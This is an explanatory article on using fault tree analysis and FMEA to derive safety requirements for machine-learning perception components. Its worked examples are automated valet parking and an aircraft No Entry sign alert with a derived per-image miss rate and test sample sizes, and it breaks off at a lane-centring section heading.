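# Fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis as sources of safety requirements for machine-learning components

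## How the two analyses work and how they produce requirements

Engineers use fault tree analysis and failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA) to work out how the parts of a system can cause harm. In a fault tree analysis, the analyst starts from one unwanted event, such as a car striking a pedestrian, and works back to its possible causes. In an FMEA, the analyst lists the ways each part can fail and follows each failure forward to its effects.

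FMEA dates from 1949 and first appeared in a US military standard, and Ford brought it into the car industry in the 1970s, according to Barsalou's *Investigation into a Potential Reduction of FMEA Efforts Using Action Priority* (2022). Fault trees date from 1961, when engineers used them to analyse a missile's launch control system, according to Jahanian's *Basic Computations in Fault Tree Analysis* (2025). According to NASA's *Fault Tree Handbook with Aerospace Applications* (Stamatelatos, Vesely and colleagues, 2002), NASA calculated the odds of a successful moon landing and return early in the Apollo programme and found them unacceptably low. The agency then relied on FMEA and other qualitative methods until the Challenger accident of 1986.

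Engineers use the two analyses to find weak points and to write requirements. If a stuck valve can cause a crash, for example, they limit how often the valve may stick. They now do the same for learned components, which are system parts that contain one or more models trained on data, plus the processing before and after those models. A typical example is the part of a car that finds traffic signs in camera images. It might be required to miss at most one sign image in ten. The main difficulty is showing that such a number follows from a safety target for the whole vehicle, as it should.

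### Fault tree analysis

The analyst first picks the fault tree's top event, usually a hazard, which is a system state that can lead to harm. The analyst then writes the causes below it and joins them with gates. The output of an OR gate occurs if any one of its inputs occurs, and the output of an AND gate occurs only if all of them do. The branches end in basic events, which are causes that the analyst does not break down further.

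At every step the analyst looks for the immediate, necessary and sufficient causes of the event above. Stamatelatos and colleagues illustrate the rule with a pipe that runs from a source through two valves to a receiver. If the top event is "no flow", an OR gate joins three causes, any of which is enough: the source runs dry, the first valve blocks, or the second valve blocks. If the top event is "flow when there should be none", the gate is an AND, because the source must supply fluid and both valves must let it through. The two trees describe the same hardware but differ because a fault tree covers only the causes of its own top event, and among those only the ones the analyst thinks realistic.

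The analyst must judge how far down to take a fault tree. A valve has more than a hundred parts, but nobody has failure data for most of them, so Stamatelatos and colleagues advise stopping at the valve. The problem is greater for learned components, because a neural network has millions of internal values and there are no failure statistics for any of them. The basic event is therefore usually something like "the component misses the object".

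Once the tree is complete, the analyst reduces it to minimal cut sets. A minimal cut set is a combination of basic events that is enough to cause the top event, but would not be enough if any event were removed. Jahanian works through a protective function with two detection paths and two shut-off valves. The first path fails if either of two sensors or a logic unit fails, and the second fails if a third sensor or a relay fails. The whole function fails if both paths fail or both valves fail. To find the cut sets, the analyst starts from the top and replaces each gate with its inputs. Inputs of an AND gate stay together in one row of a table, while inputs of an OR gate go into separate rows. Three ways to lose the first path and two ways to lose the second make six pairs, and the two valves make a seventh. Every set contains two events, so no single failure disables the function.

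Probabilities come next. For an AND gate with inputs A and B,

P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B, given A).

If A and B are independent, the second factor is simply P(B) and the two probabilities multiply. For an OR gate,

P(A or B) = P(A) + P(B) − P(A and B).

When all the probabilities are small, the last term hardly matters, and adding up the cut sets slightly overestimates the total. In Jahanian's example, each valve is out of action with a probability of about 0.0066, so the valve pair contributes 0.0000429 to the function's total of 0.0000450. That one cut set out of seven accounts for about 95% of the risk, so much better sensors would barely improve the system. Stamatelatos and colleagues report that often only 10% to 20% of the basic events contribute significantly.

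To obtain a requirement, engineers apply this arithmetic from the top of the tree down. They start with a quantitative safety objective, which is the highest acceptable probability of a hazard or of an event that contributes to it. In aviation, regulators supply such targets. The engineers then choose probabilities for the basic events that keep the total within the limit. For example, if two sensors must both fail before harm follows, and the limit is 1 in 10,000, they can allow each sensor 1 failure in 100, or allow one sensor 1 in 10 and the other 1 in 1,000. The tree fixes only the product of the two probabilities, so engineers have to justify the split on other grounds, such as cost or what each sensor can achieve.

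### When two sensors miss the same object

Multiplying probabilities is valid only if the failures are independent, and often they are not. A common-cause failure is the failure of several supposedly independent parts for one shared reason, such as a manufacturing flaw, a maintenance error or a harsh environment. Stamatelatos and colleagues give the example of three redundant components that each fail once in 1,000 times. If they fail independently, all three fail together once in a billion times. But if 1% of failures have a cause that disables all three, the joint probability rises to 1 in 100,000, which is 10,000 times higher.

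The simplest way to allow for this is the beta-factor model, in which beta is the fraction of a component's failures that come from a shared cause. In an invented example, a car has a camera and a radar that each miss 1 object in 100. The car is in danger only if both miss the same object, so the fault tree has an AND gate. If the misses are independent, the probability that both sensors miss an object is 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000.

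Suppose instead that a tenth of the misses have a shared cause, say an object half hidden behind a parked van. Each sensor's miss probability of 0.01 then splits into a shared part of 0.001 and an independent part of 0.009. Both sensors miss with probability

0.001 + 0.009 × 0.009 = 0.001081,

or about 1 in 925. Nearly all of it comes from the shared part. Put another way, once the camera has missed an object, the chance that the radar misses it too is about 11%, where the independent calculation assumed 1%.

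The effect on the requirement is just as large. The table below varies beta in the same invented example. Its last column shows the miss rate each sensor could have if the target for a joint miss were 1 in 10,000.

| Share of misses with a common cause | Both sensors miss | Permitted miss rate per sensor |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 100 |
| 1% | about 1 in 5,050 | about 1 in 160 |
| 10% | about 1 in 925 | about 1 in 1,000 |
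| All | 1 in 100 | 1 in 10,000 |

The safety target is the same in every row, so a requirement of "miss at most 1 object in 100" follows from it only if someone can show that the misses are very nearly independent. For pumps and valves, engineers estimate beta from records of past failures. A new pair of perception components has no such record. The obvious substitute is to test both sensors on the same scenes and count how often they miss together, because separate tests of each sensor can't be used to estimate beta.

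### Failure mode and effects analysis

An FMEA is a table of failure modes, the particular ways in which a component can go wrong. A small example in the NASA handbook covers two amplifiers in parallel, either of which can carry the signal alone. Each fails with a probability of 1 in 1,000. Open circuits account for 90% of failures, short circuits for 5%, and 28 rarer modes for the remaining 5%. An open circuit in one amplifier is harmless because the other still carries the signal. A short circuit in either makes the system fail, and Stamatelatos and colleagues conservatively assume that the rarer modes do too. Across both amplifiers, the probabilities of these serious modes add up to 2 in 10,000. Treating every amplifier failure as fatal to the system would have given 2 in 1,000.

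The car industry's version has more columns. For each item, the team records the function, failure mode, effect and cause, along with the controls already in place to prevent or detect the failure. Barsalou mentions a headlight switch that sticks in the "on" position in cold weather. The sticking is the failure mode, the cause might be stiff grease, and the effect might be a flat battery. A design FMEA covers the product, and a process FMEA covers the steps that make it. Whether something is a cause, a mode or an effect depends on which part of the causal chain the analyst is examining. For example, a missed pedestrian is a failure mode of a perception component, an effect of poor training data and a cause of late braking.

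The team then gives three ratings from 1 to 10. Severity rates the effect, and occurrence rates how often the cause arises. Detection rates how well the controls catch the cause or the failure mode, with 10 meaning that they will almost certainly miss it. In an FMEA of a perception system, this rating is easy to confuse with a camera's detection of objects, which is unrelated. Multiplying the three ratings gives the risk priority number, between 1 and 1,000, and teams traditionally addressed the highest numbers first.

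The multiplication gives all three ratings equal weight, which leads to odd results. In 2019 the American and German car industry associations merged their FMEA manuals into one handbook and dropped the number. The handbook has tables for an action priority of high, medium or low, as AIAG (2019), the American association, announced. The tables give most weight to severity and least to detection. Barsalou supplies these examples:

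| Severity | Occurrence | Detection | Risk priority number | Action priority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 6 | 2 | 120 | High |
| 2 | 6 | 10 | 120 | Low |
| 9 | 3 | 7 | 189 | High |
| 8 | 1 | 5 | 40 | Low |

The first line describes a threat to life with good controls, and the second describes a nuisance that customers barely notice. The team must act on a high priority or record a strong reason for not acting. It does not have to act on a low one. The change does not necessarily reduce the work. Barsalou simulated 10,000 combinations of ratings and found that acting on every high and medium priority required as many actions as the common rule of acting on every risk priority number of 100 or more.

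Requirements come from the actions. The handbook's seven steps are planning, structure analysis, function analysis, failure analysis, risk analysis, optimisation and documentation. VDA QMC's *Failure Mode and Effects Analysis* (2023), a summary from the German association's quality centre, lists better product and process requirements as a result of the optimisation step. For example, a team worried about the headlight switch might require it to work at −30 °C. The ratings only rank the lines of the table, so an engineer who needs a permitted failure probability, such as one miss in ten, has to find it elsewhere.

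### What each method misses

FMEA looks at one fault at a time. The amplifier table has no line for both amplifiers failing open, although that too would stop the signal. If the failures are independent, this omission is harmless, because the probability of a double open circuit is less than 1 in a million. If a tenth of the open circuits have a shared cause, the probability is about 9 in 100,000, nearly half the table's total. A fault tree would show the pair as a minimal cut set, and the analyst could see that the two amplifiers are identical and so might share a cause of failure.

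Fault trees have a different weakness, because they cover only the hazards and causes that the analyst thinks of. An FMEA works forward from every part and so finds effects that nobody had put at the top of a tree. Stamatelatos and colleagues therefore want both kinds of analysis. They warn against joining FMEA tables together to make a fault tree, since the tables do not show how causes combine or overlap, and say an FMEA should instead be used to check a tree for gaps. They also caution that FMEA and related methods are futile if the work becomes form-filling.

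### From a hazard to a perception requirement: valet parking

In 2019, Schönemann, Winner and colleagues carried out the full top-down derivation for automated valet parking in *Fault Tree-Based Derivation of Safety Requirements for Automated Driving*. The driver gets out at the entrance of a car park, and the empty car finds its space with help from a management system in the building. Pedestrians and ordinary cars use the same lanes.

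The team split the operation into scenarios and looked for hazards in each. Every hazard led to a safety goal, a top-level requirement that the hazard must not occur. The nine goals range from preventing activation outside the car park to alerting a human supervisor in case of fire. Each goal has an automotive safety integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. Schönemann (2019) explains in *Derive Safety Requirements for Automated Driving* that the level depends on how severe the harm would be, how often the situation arises and how well people could control it. The goal of preventing collisions with persons has level C.

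A violation of this goal is the top event of the fault tree. An OR gate beneath it joins three branches, in which the car perceives its surroundings wrongly (sense), chooses a harmful path (plan) or carries out the path wrongly (act). Schönemann and colleagues divide the sense branch by kind of error. The car may misjudge an object's position, size or speed; overlook a real object or report one that does not exist; or mistake one type of object for another. Each cause in the tree becomes a requirement that the car not make that error.

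Some of these requirements contain numbers that can be traced to specific driving situations. The narrowest lane the team considered is 2.75 m wide and the widest permitted vehicle is 2.50 m, which leaves 12.5 cm on each side. The errors in the car's own position and the object's position must together stay within that gap. Splitting it equally allows 6.25 cm for each error. For a car park with spaces 2.30 m wide and no oversized vehicles, the same reasoning gives 7.5 cm. The sensor range comes from a head-on encounter between the automated car and a human driver, both travelling at 30 km/h. The automated car covers 4.2 m before its brakes take effect, and the driver, who needs 1.5 seconds to react, covers 14.2 m. The two cars then need a combined 8.7 m to brake. With a margin of half a metre, the required sensor range is 27.5 m.

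These numbers follow from the goal, given the assumptions, and a critic can test each assumption separately. Dividing the 12.5 cm equally is just convenient. The braking figure of 8 m/s² is for a nearly dry floor; at 5 m/s² the required range grows to almost 33 m. A critic can also ask whether the human driver will brake at all.

The requirement that matters most for a learned component concerns error rates: "The system shall have an ASIL-dependent false positive and false negative rate." ASIL is the safety integrity level, a false negative is a missed object and a false positive is a phantom one. The permitted miss rate therefore depends on level C, but the study gives no rate for that or any other level, and its fault tree could not supply one because it contains no probabilities. The team used geometry to derive values in centimetres and metres from the goal, but this method could not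 determine how often the perception may be wrong. No test could establish whether a component meets a neighbouring requirement: "The system's object classification shall not lead to harmful situational interpretation."

The team acknowledges that the method has limits. It suits only goals that follow the pattern of sensing, planning and acting, which excludes secure communication between car and building. The top of the tree is also one large OR gate, so a serious error in any branch is enough to violate the goal. The tree does not account for the redundancy a second sensor would provide.

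### Why a learned component fits badly

Safety engineers distinguish random failures from systematic ones. A random failure occurs at an unpredictable time because hardware wears out or breaks, and a rate per hour describes it well. A systematic failure comes from a mistake in specification or design and recurs whenever the same conditions do. The learned model, the trained function inside a learned component, does not wear out. Once engineers have frozen it, the same image always gives the same output, right or wrong. The computer that runs it can still break, and fault trees cover that in the usual way.

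The miss rate of such a model therefore depends on the inputs as well as the model. Suppose the invented camera misses 1 object in 200 in ordinary light and 1 in 10 in low sun. If 5% of objects appear in low sun, it misses about 1 in 100 overall. On a route where 20% do, the same camera and software miss about 1 in 42. A requirement of "1 in 100" means little without the mix of conditions it assumes, and that mix has to match the operational design domain, the stated conditions under which a system is meant to work.

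Jahanian describes three common ways to model a basic event in a fault tree. Two of them rely on a failure rate and on repair or periodic testing, neither of which makes sense for a frozen model. The third, a fixed probability, does fit, but it doesn't give a frequency. To get from "1 missed pedestrian in 100" to collisions per hour, the analyst also needs to know how often pedestrians step into the car's path. That figure comes from traffic, and an error in it makes the requirement as inaccurate as an error in the miss rate would.

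Duplicating a machine-learning model also gives less protection than duplicating a pump. Two identical pumps rarely wear out at the same time, but two copies of the same frozen model always make the same mistake on the same image. The common-cause factor beta is therefore 1, and the second copy gives no protection against these mistakes. Successive video frames have a milder form of the problem because they look almost alike, so ten frames of an overlooked pedestrian give the model far fewer than ten independent chances to detect him.

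Both methods assume that an engineer can specify what a part should do, since a failure is a departure from that specification. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025), a report by a US expert committee, points out that the specification of a learned component is its set of training examples. This specification is always incomplete, because nobody can collect an example of every possible input. It can also contain patterns that nobody intended. The committee mentions a model for telling bears from dogs that relied on snow in the background. An FMEA team working from the written function, "distinguish bears from dogs", would have had little reason to list "calls a dog in snow a bear" as a failure mode.

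The committee also describes how designers set an accuracy target in practice. They train the component on increasing amounts of data, plot how its accuracy improves and estimate how much data a given accuracy would need. They then weigh the cost of the data against the remaining errors and the cost of dealing with those errors elsewhere in the system. This is sensible engineering, but it bases the target on what the component can achieve, whereas a fault tree derives it from what the system can tolerate. If the two targets agree, someone should check that the fault-tree target was not adjusted to match the achievable one.

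As one remedy, the National Academies favour setting a separate accuracy level for each scenario, so that good results in easy conditions cannot hide bad ones in rare conditions. The invented camera would have one limit for ordinary light and another for low sun. In 2025 the committee concluded overall that machine-learning components fell short of safety-critical standards because they rested on statistical assumptions that discount rare events.

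### Harm without a fault: the three automotive standards

A learned component can also cause harm when nothing has broken and nobody has made a programming error. Three documents from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) each cover a different part of this problem for road vehicles.

ISO 26262, the oldest of the standards, covers hazards that arise when electrical and electronic systems malfunction, through either random hardware failures or systematic failures. The valet parking study takes its hazard analysis, safety goals and integrity levels from this standard. ISO 26262 assumes that the intended function is safe, so harm can come only from a departure from that function. This assumption fails for a camera that works exactly as designed but cannot see into low sun.

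ISO 21448 was written for such cases. ISO (2022) calls the underlying weakness a functional insufficiency, meaning that the specification is incomplete or the performance is not good enough. A triggering condition is a circumstance, such as low sun, that turns the insufficiency into hazardous behaviour. ISO names machine learning as an area where these problems arise. It concedes that one could regard functional insufficiencies as systematic faults, but treats them separately because they need different remedies, including better sensors, restrictions on use, tests in many scenarios and monitoring on the road.

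An example in the standard shows how closely this resembles a fault tree. A car has a motorway assistant that steers and a camera that monitors the driver's attention. Harm occurs only if the steering assistant meets a condition it cannot handle, the driver is inattentive, and the camera meets a condition in which it fails to detect the inattention. In a fault tree, an AND gate would join these three conditions, and some researchers have built such trees. The warning about common causes applies here too, because one circumstance could trigger both insufficiencies. For the top of the tree, ISO 21448 allows a numerical criterion taken from traffic statistics, such as one accident in a given number of kilometres.

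The newest of the three, ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (2024), also known as ISO/PAS 8800, is a publicly available specification, a step below a full international standard. It applies to AI elements in road vehicles, mainly those that use machine learning. It covers random hardware errors and systematic errors, as well as "output insufficiencies", the wrong outputs that result when a triggering condition combines with a functional insufficiency in a component. ISO's draft of August 2024 had separate subclauses on choosing metrics and thresholds and on deriving safety requirements, followed by a clause on data. ISO already lists both ISO 21448 and ISO/PAS 8800 for revision.

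## An aircraft braking system: from a fault tree to a permitted miss rate

The valet parking study required a false negative rate but gave no figure for it. An assessment of a braking system for taxiing aircraft gives one, and a reader can check each step of the derivation. Dmitriev, Rhein and colleagues (2024) first assessed the system in *Safety Assessment of a Machine Learning-Based Aircraft Emergency Braking System*. Pai (2025), at NASA's Ames Research Center, corrected and extended their work in *Relating System Safety and Machine Learnt Model Performance*, and derived the requirement that a neural network miss at most one sign image in ten.

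The system warns pilots who are about to taxi past a No Entry sign, beyond which there may be a road or a taxiway for traffic in the other direction. A camera on the aircraft films the view ahead, and pre-processing turns the video into images. The network looks for a No Entry sign in each image. Post-processing then collects the results for twelve images and confirms the sign if the network detected it in enough of them. The network and the two processing steps make up the learned component. Its confirmation goes to a controller, which alerts the crew through the aircraft's warning system. The controller can also apply the brakes, but Pai leaves that function out.

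The number twelve depends on how quickly the aircraft can stop. It taxis at up to 30 knots, or 15.4 m/s, and brakes at up to 6 m/s². The pilot needs 3 seconds to react, and the network has to find the sign from at most 85 m away. The aircraft travels 46 m while the pilot reacts and another 20 m while braking. That leaves 19 m, which it covers in 1.2 seconds. At ten images a second, the network gets twelve images in that time. Ten a second is the minimum camera rate for a related sign classifier that Schumann describes in *Machine-Learning for Safety Critical Airborne Applications*.

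### The safety target

Aviation engineers call a hazard a failure condition. They identify failure conditions in a functional hazard assessment, which considers what happens if each function of an aircraft is lost or malfunctions. They then grade each failure condition by severity. The table below summarises the grades in *System Safety Analysis and Assessment for Part 23 Airplanes* (2011), a US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) guide for small aeroplanes, and adds the development assurance level that Schumann lists for each.

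| Severity | Typical effect | Development assurance level |
|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Several deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | A |
| Hazardous | The crew can no longer do their tasks reliably, or an occupant is badly hurt or killed | B |
| Major | A significant loss of safety margin, possibly with injuries | C |
| Minor | A slight loss of safety margin or slightly more work for the crew | D |
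| No safety effect | None | E |

The development assurance level determines how rigorously engineers must work to find and correct mistakes in requirements, design and implementation. Severity also determines the quantitative safety objective, which permits a lower probability for a worse effect.

In conventional practice, hardware gets a share of the quantitative safety objective because parts break at random. Software gets only a development assurance level, because its mistakes are systematic and the aviation software standards deliberately avoid failure probabilities. Pai expects regulators to require both for learned components. Engineers would then need a way to convert a safety objective into the scores they use for neural networks, and existing guidance does not provide one. *Recommendations on Evidence and Process for Certification of Learning-enabled Components* (Agogino, Brat and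 colleagues, 2024), a NASA report that Pai co-wrote, lists many kinds of evidence but does not specify how much is enough for a component of a given criticality.

The functional hazard assessment gives the sign alert a severity of minor, because pilots look for the signs themselves and the alert is a backup in case they are distracted. Schumann puts a sign classifier at level D if it only informs the crew, at the stricter level C if it can also make an emergency stop, and at level A or B, stricter still, if it is used for fully autonomous taxiing. The Munich group behind the braking system had already raised an earlier classifier from level D to level C in *Runway Sign Classifier* (2023).

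A minor failure condition may occur with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000 per flight hour. The FAA defines this figure as an average, which engineers normally calculate by dividing the probability that the condition occurs on a typical flight by the length of the flight in hours. For the four-hour flight assumed here, the limit is therefore 4 in 1,000 per flight.

The next step is the preliminary system safety assessment. Engineers work out how failures of parts of the planned architecture lead to each failure condition, and divide the objective among the parts, often with a fault tree. By Pai's account, the learned component's allowance for missed signs in the 2024 tree was 4 in 10,000 per flight, a tenth of the total. The assessment also assumed that an aircraft meets two No Entry signs on an average flight, so halving the allowance gives an effective objective of 2 in 10,000. Pai expresses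 this per taxi operation, which makes sense if the aircraft meets one sign before take-off and one after landing.

Only the first of these numbers comes from the regulator. The analysts chose the share of one tenth and assumed that an aircraft encounters two signs per flight at airports. If it encountered six, the limit for each sign would have to be one third as high.

### The corrected fault tree

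The 2024 functional hazard assessment included both loss and malfunction of the alert. Dmitriev and colleagues counted an alert with no sign present as a malfunction, but in the fault tree they treated a missing alert as a loss of the function. Pai considers this a mistake, since an alert can fail to appear when the controller and the warning system are both on and working, because the network did not recognise the sign.

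The distinction affects which remedies work. Engineers can deal with a lost function by monitoring power supplies and data links or by having the computer test itself. These measures would detect no fault in a network that had just overlooked a sign.

The top event of Pai's revised tree is a malfunction of the alert, meaning a false or missing alert. It can be caused by the warning system displaying the alert wrongly, an error in the system's alerting logic, or a malfunction of the controller. The controller can malfunction because of an error in its own logic or a wrong input from the learned component. The input is wrong if the component confirms a sign that is not there or fails to confirm one that is.

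The recommended practice in aviation handles errors in conventional software through the development assurance level, so they do not appear as events in the tree. Random hardware failures appear as one combined event. Under the same practice, the tree should include only the hardware failures of the learned component. Pai departs from this practice by including the component's insufficient performance as a basic event with a probability.

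Pai also treats the post-processing as part of the learned component, whereas Dmitriev and colleagues treated it as part of the controller and called it tracking. The safety objective therefore applies to the confirmed result from twelve images, and the permitted error for one image has to be derived from that objective.

The correction left the probabilities unchanged because Pai kept the earlier budgets for comparison. Pai also argues that the architecture makes the budget conservative. The system has a single channel, so a failure of any part disables all of it. A design with a second, different channel could allow more errors in each channel.

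### A failure probability for a deterministic model

A frozen model always gives the same answer to the same image, which seems to rule out a failure probability. Pai's solution is to take the randomness from the inputs. If some images are more common than others, the probability of failure is the combined probability of all the images that the network gets wrong:

P(failure) = sum of P(x) over all inputs x that the model gets wrong.

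The invented camera's overall miss rate of about 1 in 100 was a sum of this kind, with the rates for ordinary light and low sun weighted by how often each condition arises.

Pai connects this definition to the generalisation error, a standard quantity in machine learning. It is a model's average loss over all the inputs it will meet in use, including those it has never seen. If each wrong answer counts as a loss of one and each right answer as zero, this average is the proportion of wrong answers, weighted by how often each input occurs, which is the failure probability. A failure probability from a fault tree can therefore serve as a limit on the generalisation error, which machine-learning engineers already estimate.

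The argument is sound, but the probability changes if the aircraft moves to an airport with worse lighting or dirtier signs. Pai accepts this and makes the figure conditional on a carefully described operational design domain and a period over which the mix of inputs stays stable. The definition is also not yet generally accepted in aviation. The 2025 draft of SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* treats a deployed model as software that is either correct or incorrect, and only the supporting hardware as random.

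### From 2 in 10,000 to one image in ten

The component fails if it does not confirm a sign that is present. Pai sets the confirmation threshold at detections in six out of twelve images, in any order. Six misses still leave six detections, so the component fails when the network misses the sign in seven or more images.

Let p be the probability that the network misses the sign in one image. If every image has the same p and the misses are independent, the number of misses follows a binomial distribution. The probability of exactly i misses is

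C(12, i) × pⁱ × (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ,

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose which i of the twelve images are the missed ones. Adding up the terms for i = 7 to i = 12 gives the probability that the component fails. In a fault tree this is a voting gate with 792 minimal cut sets, one for each way of choosing seven images out of twelve.

The sum reaches the objective of 2 in 10,000 when p is about 0.124. Pai chooses a somewhat stricter value of 0.1. The first term is then

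792 × 0.1⁷ × 0.9⁵ = 0.0000468,

and the remaining five bring the total to 0.0000502, or about 5 in 100,000. That is a quarter of what the objective allows.

Several requirements follow. The component as a whole must have a rate of failing to detect a sign below 2 in 10,000 taxi operations. The post-processing must confirm a sign whenever at least six of the twelve images contain a detection. The network may have a generalisation error of at most 0.124, and in tests it may miss at most 10% of the sign images. Engineers usually state this last limit as a recall (the proportion of real signs that the network finds) of at least 0.9.

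Another requirement limits the proportion of misses in a set of twelve images to 0.187. Pai calculates this limit by adding one standard deviation, about 1.04, to the average number of misses, 1.2, and dividing by twelve. The limit is hard to justify from the safety objective. Three misses out of twelve exceed it, although the component could miss three more and still confirm the sign. A network with a 10% chance of missing each image, independently of the others, would exceed the limit in about 11% of sequences.

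The table below applies the binomial formula under other assumptions to show which ones affect the permitted miss rate most. Every row assumes independent misses.

| Images | Detections needed | Objective for the component | Permitted miss rate per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 6 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.124 |
| 12 | 5 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.173 |
| 12 | 7 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.083 |
| 12 | 6 | 2 in 100,000 | 0.087 |
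| 12 | 6 | 2 in 1,000 | 0.179 |
| 5 | 3 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.028 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 in 10,000 | 0.0002 |

For thresholds between five and seven detections, Pai gives a range of roughly 0.087 to 0.177, read from a graph.

Making the safety objective ten times stricter lowers the permitted miss rate only from 0.124 to 0.087, because seven misses have to coincide and a small reduction in p makes that much less likely. The analysts' somewhat arbitrary choice of a tenth for the learned component therefore matters less than it first appears.

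The number of images matters far more. If the aircraft could brake at only 4 m/s², perhaps on a wet surface, the pilot would need another 10 m to stop. The network would have time for only five images, and if confirmation required three detections, the permitted miss rate would fall to 0.028. With a single image, it would equal the objective of 2 in 10,000. Most of the increase from that figure to one in ten comes from combining twelve images, and that gain depends on the assumption that the misses are independent.

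The 2024 assessment had a looser requirement, allowing up to 0.19 misses per image and confirming a sign after five detections. Pai considers the justification for both numbers weak. The assessment used a Poisson distribution, a common approximation for counts of rare events, but stated that a binomial distribution would be more precise. With the same miss rate and detection threshold, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 4 in 10,000. This is twice the effective objective, though it matches the objective before it was halved to account for two signs per flight. To meet the effective objective with five detections, the network would have to keep its miss rate to about 0.17.

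### How many test images

Nobody can measure the generalisation error directly, because that would require every image the system will ever meet. Engineers measure the miss rate on a sample and need to know how far it may be from the true rate. Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which limits the chance of a misleading sample:

P(true and measured rates differ by more than ε) ≤ 2 × exp(−2 × η × ε²).

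Here η is the number of independent samples and ε is the tolerance, the largest acceptable difference between the two rates. The inequality holds for any distribution of images, provided the samples come from the same distribution as the images in use.

The gap between the true limit of 0.124 and the test limit of 0.1 is 0.024. Pai applies a safety margin of one half, so the tolerance is 0.012. The other choice is the acceptable chance of a misleading sample, which Pai sets at 1 in 1,000. Rearranging the inequality gives

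η ≥ ln(2 / 0.001) / (2 × 0.012²),

or at least 26,393 samples. A network that passes with a measured miss rate of 0.1 would then very probably have a true rate below 0.112.

The test limit should not be too close to 0.124, because the sample size grows with the square of the precision required. If the test limit were 0.12, the same calculation would give a tolerance of 0.002 and a sample of about 950,000. The stricter limit is harder for the network to meet but makes the test practical.

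Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it doesn't use what engineers know about the distribution. Pai mentions the normal approximation to the binomial as an alternative, which would require only about 6,800 samples for the same tolerance and chance of error. The chance of error is a convention. Pai relates its value of 1 in 1,000 to the size of the safety objective, but the chance of error is the risk that the test sample is unrepresentative by bad luck, while the safety objective is how often the component may fail in service.

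The samples also have to be independent, and twelve nearly identical frames from one approach provide much less evidence than twelve independent samples. To be safe, engineers would need something like 26,393 separate approaches, with a suitable mix of airports, weather and times of day.

### When all the images fail together

The same similarity between frames undermines the binomial calculation. Pai checks each condition for using it. The number of images is fixed, each image has only two possible outcomes, and the miss probability stays constant as long as the mix of inputs does. But Pai states that the images are not independent, because they come from one continuous video and the network has no memory or randomness that would make its answers to similar frames differ.

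In the worst case, the network either finds the sign in all twelve images or misses it in all of them. A miss rate of 0.1 per image then means that the component misses 1 sign in 10. The objective is 2 in 10,000, so the failure probability is 500 times too high even though the network meets its per-image requirement.

If the network misses the sign in all twelve images on 1 approach in 5,000, those approaches alone account for all the failures the objective allows. Yet they would contribute only 1 in 500 of the permitted image misses, so they would barely affect the result of a test that scores images separately.

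The component can fall short of the objective even if the images of a sign do not all fail together. Suppose that 2% of signs are so faded that the network misses them in half the images, that it misses the rest in about 9%, and that for any given sign the misses are independent from one image to the next. The average miss rate is 0.1, as required. But the network misses about 39% of the faded signs in seven or more of the twelve images, so the component fails to confirm them. Overall, the component misses almost 8 signs in 1,000, nearly 40 times the objective.

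A network can also fail the requirement and still meet the safety objective. If it missed exactly every fifth image, its miss rate would be 0.2, but no twelve consecutive images would contain more than three misses, so the component would confirm every sign. A miss rate of at most 0.1 per image is therefore neither sufficient nor necessary for meeting the safety objective.

Pai replies that engineers may use the binomial model only to set the requirements, not to verify them. They must test the finished component with realistic, correlated images against all the requirements, including the limit of 2 in 10,000 for the component as a whole. A component that passes all these tests meets the objective, whatever the pattern of its misses.

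This reply defends the set of requirements as a whole, but it reduces the limit of one missed image in ten to a design target. Engineers ensure that the safety target is met by testing the component against it directly. The people training the network use the image limit to judge roughly how good the network has to be before a full test is worth running. A certification argument that reported only a recall of 0.9 would omit the component test, on which safety depends.

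Pai also argues that random misses lie between the best case, in which the network is always right, and the worst, in which it is consistently wrong. Pai therefore concludes that requirements based on random misses describe the worst tolerable behaviour. This holds for a component that has passed the component-level test, but not for one that has passed only the image test, because its misses may be more closely linked than random ones.

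Component-level tests use whole image sequences. Each approach to a sign is one trial, which succeeds if the post-processing confirms the sign. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below 2 in 10,000, engineers would need about 15,000 independent approaches without a single failure. Even a component with a true failure rate of 5 in 100,000, the figure from the binomial calculation, would pass this test slightly less than half the time.

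These numbers are large, but the image test already requires a similar effort. If engineers collect 26,393 separate approaches to obtain independent images, they can record all twelve images each time and run the sequence test on the same data. If at most one approach failed, they could claim a failure rate below 2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. Pai derives the requirements but does not test a network against them, so it is unknown how a real network's misses cluster in this case.

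Simulated approaches would be cheaper to collect than real ones. For the related sign classifier, Schumann describes using a flight simulator to generate images of different airports, landscapes, times and weather, with real images making up a fifth of the test set. Simulation can supply thousands of sequences, but they will include the faded sign from the example above only if somebody thinks to simulate it. Misses would also have to cluster as they do in real approaches, which is harder to check than whether a single frame looks realistic.

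### False alerts and disturbed images

The derivation covers only taxiing with a No Entry sign in view. Pai assumes that the scene contains nothing that could be mistaken for such a sign and concentrates on missed detections. The basic event in the revised tree also includes false confirmations, but Pai assigns the entire 2 in 10,000 to missed signs and acknowledges that the requirements are therefore too optimistic. Reserving half the budget for false confirmations would lower the permitted miss rate from 0.124 to about 0.111, which is still above the chosen 0.1.

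It is less clear that false confirmations would stay within their half. An aircraft passes few No Entry signs but taxis for minutes without one in view, and every set of twelve images is another chance for a false alert. Suppose the network sees a sign where there is none in 1 image in 10, independently. The probability of six or more such errors in twelve images is about 5 in 10,000. Ten minutes of taxiing produce about 500 separate sets of twelve, so roughly one such taxi in four would bring a false alert. A lower confirmation threshold makes missed signs rarer but false alerts more common, so engineers cannot choose it properly from the miss rate alone. Pai proposes extending the binomial model to a multinomial one, which allows more than two outcomes per image.

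The requirements also leave out robustness, the network's ability to cope with disturbed or abnormal inputs. Pai assumes that the camera works normally, the data arrive intact and in order, and pre-processing adds nothing harmful to the images. Rain on the lens or a slightly displaced camera could affect all twelve images at once. Pai regards most such failures as a sign that engineers described the operational design domain too narrowly, and suggests splitting the generalisation error into one part for disturbed inputs and another for ordinary unseen ones. The two parts would share the limit of 0.124, so any allowance for a wet lens would reduce the number of signs the network may miss in clear conditions.

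## A lane-centring system: from an hourly risk target to accuracy, recall and precision

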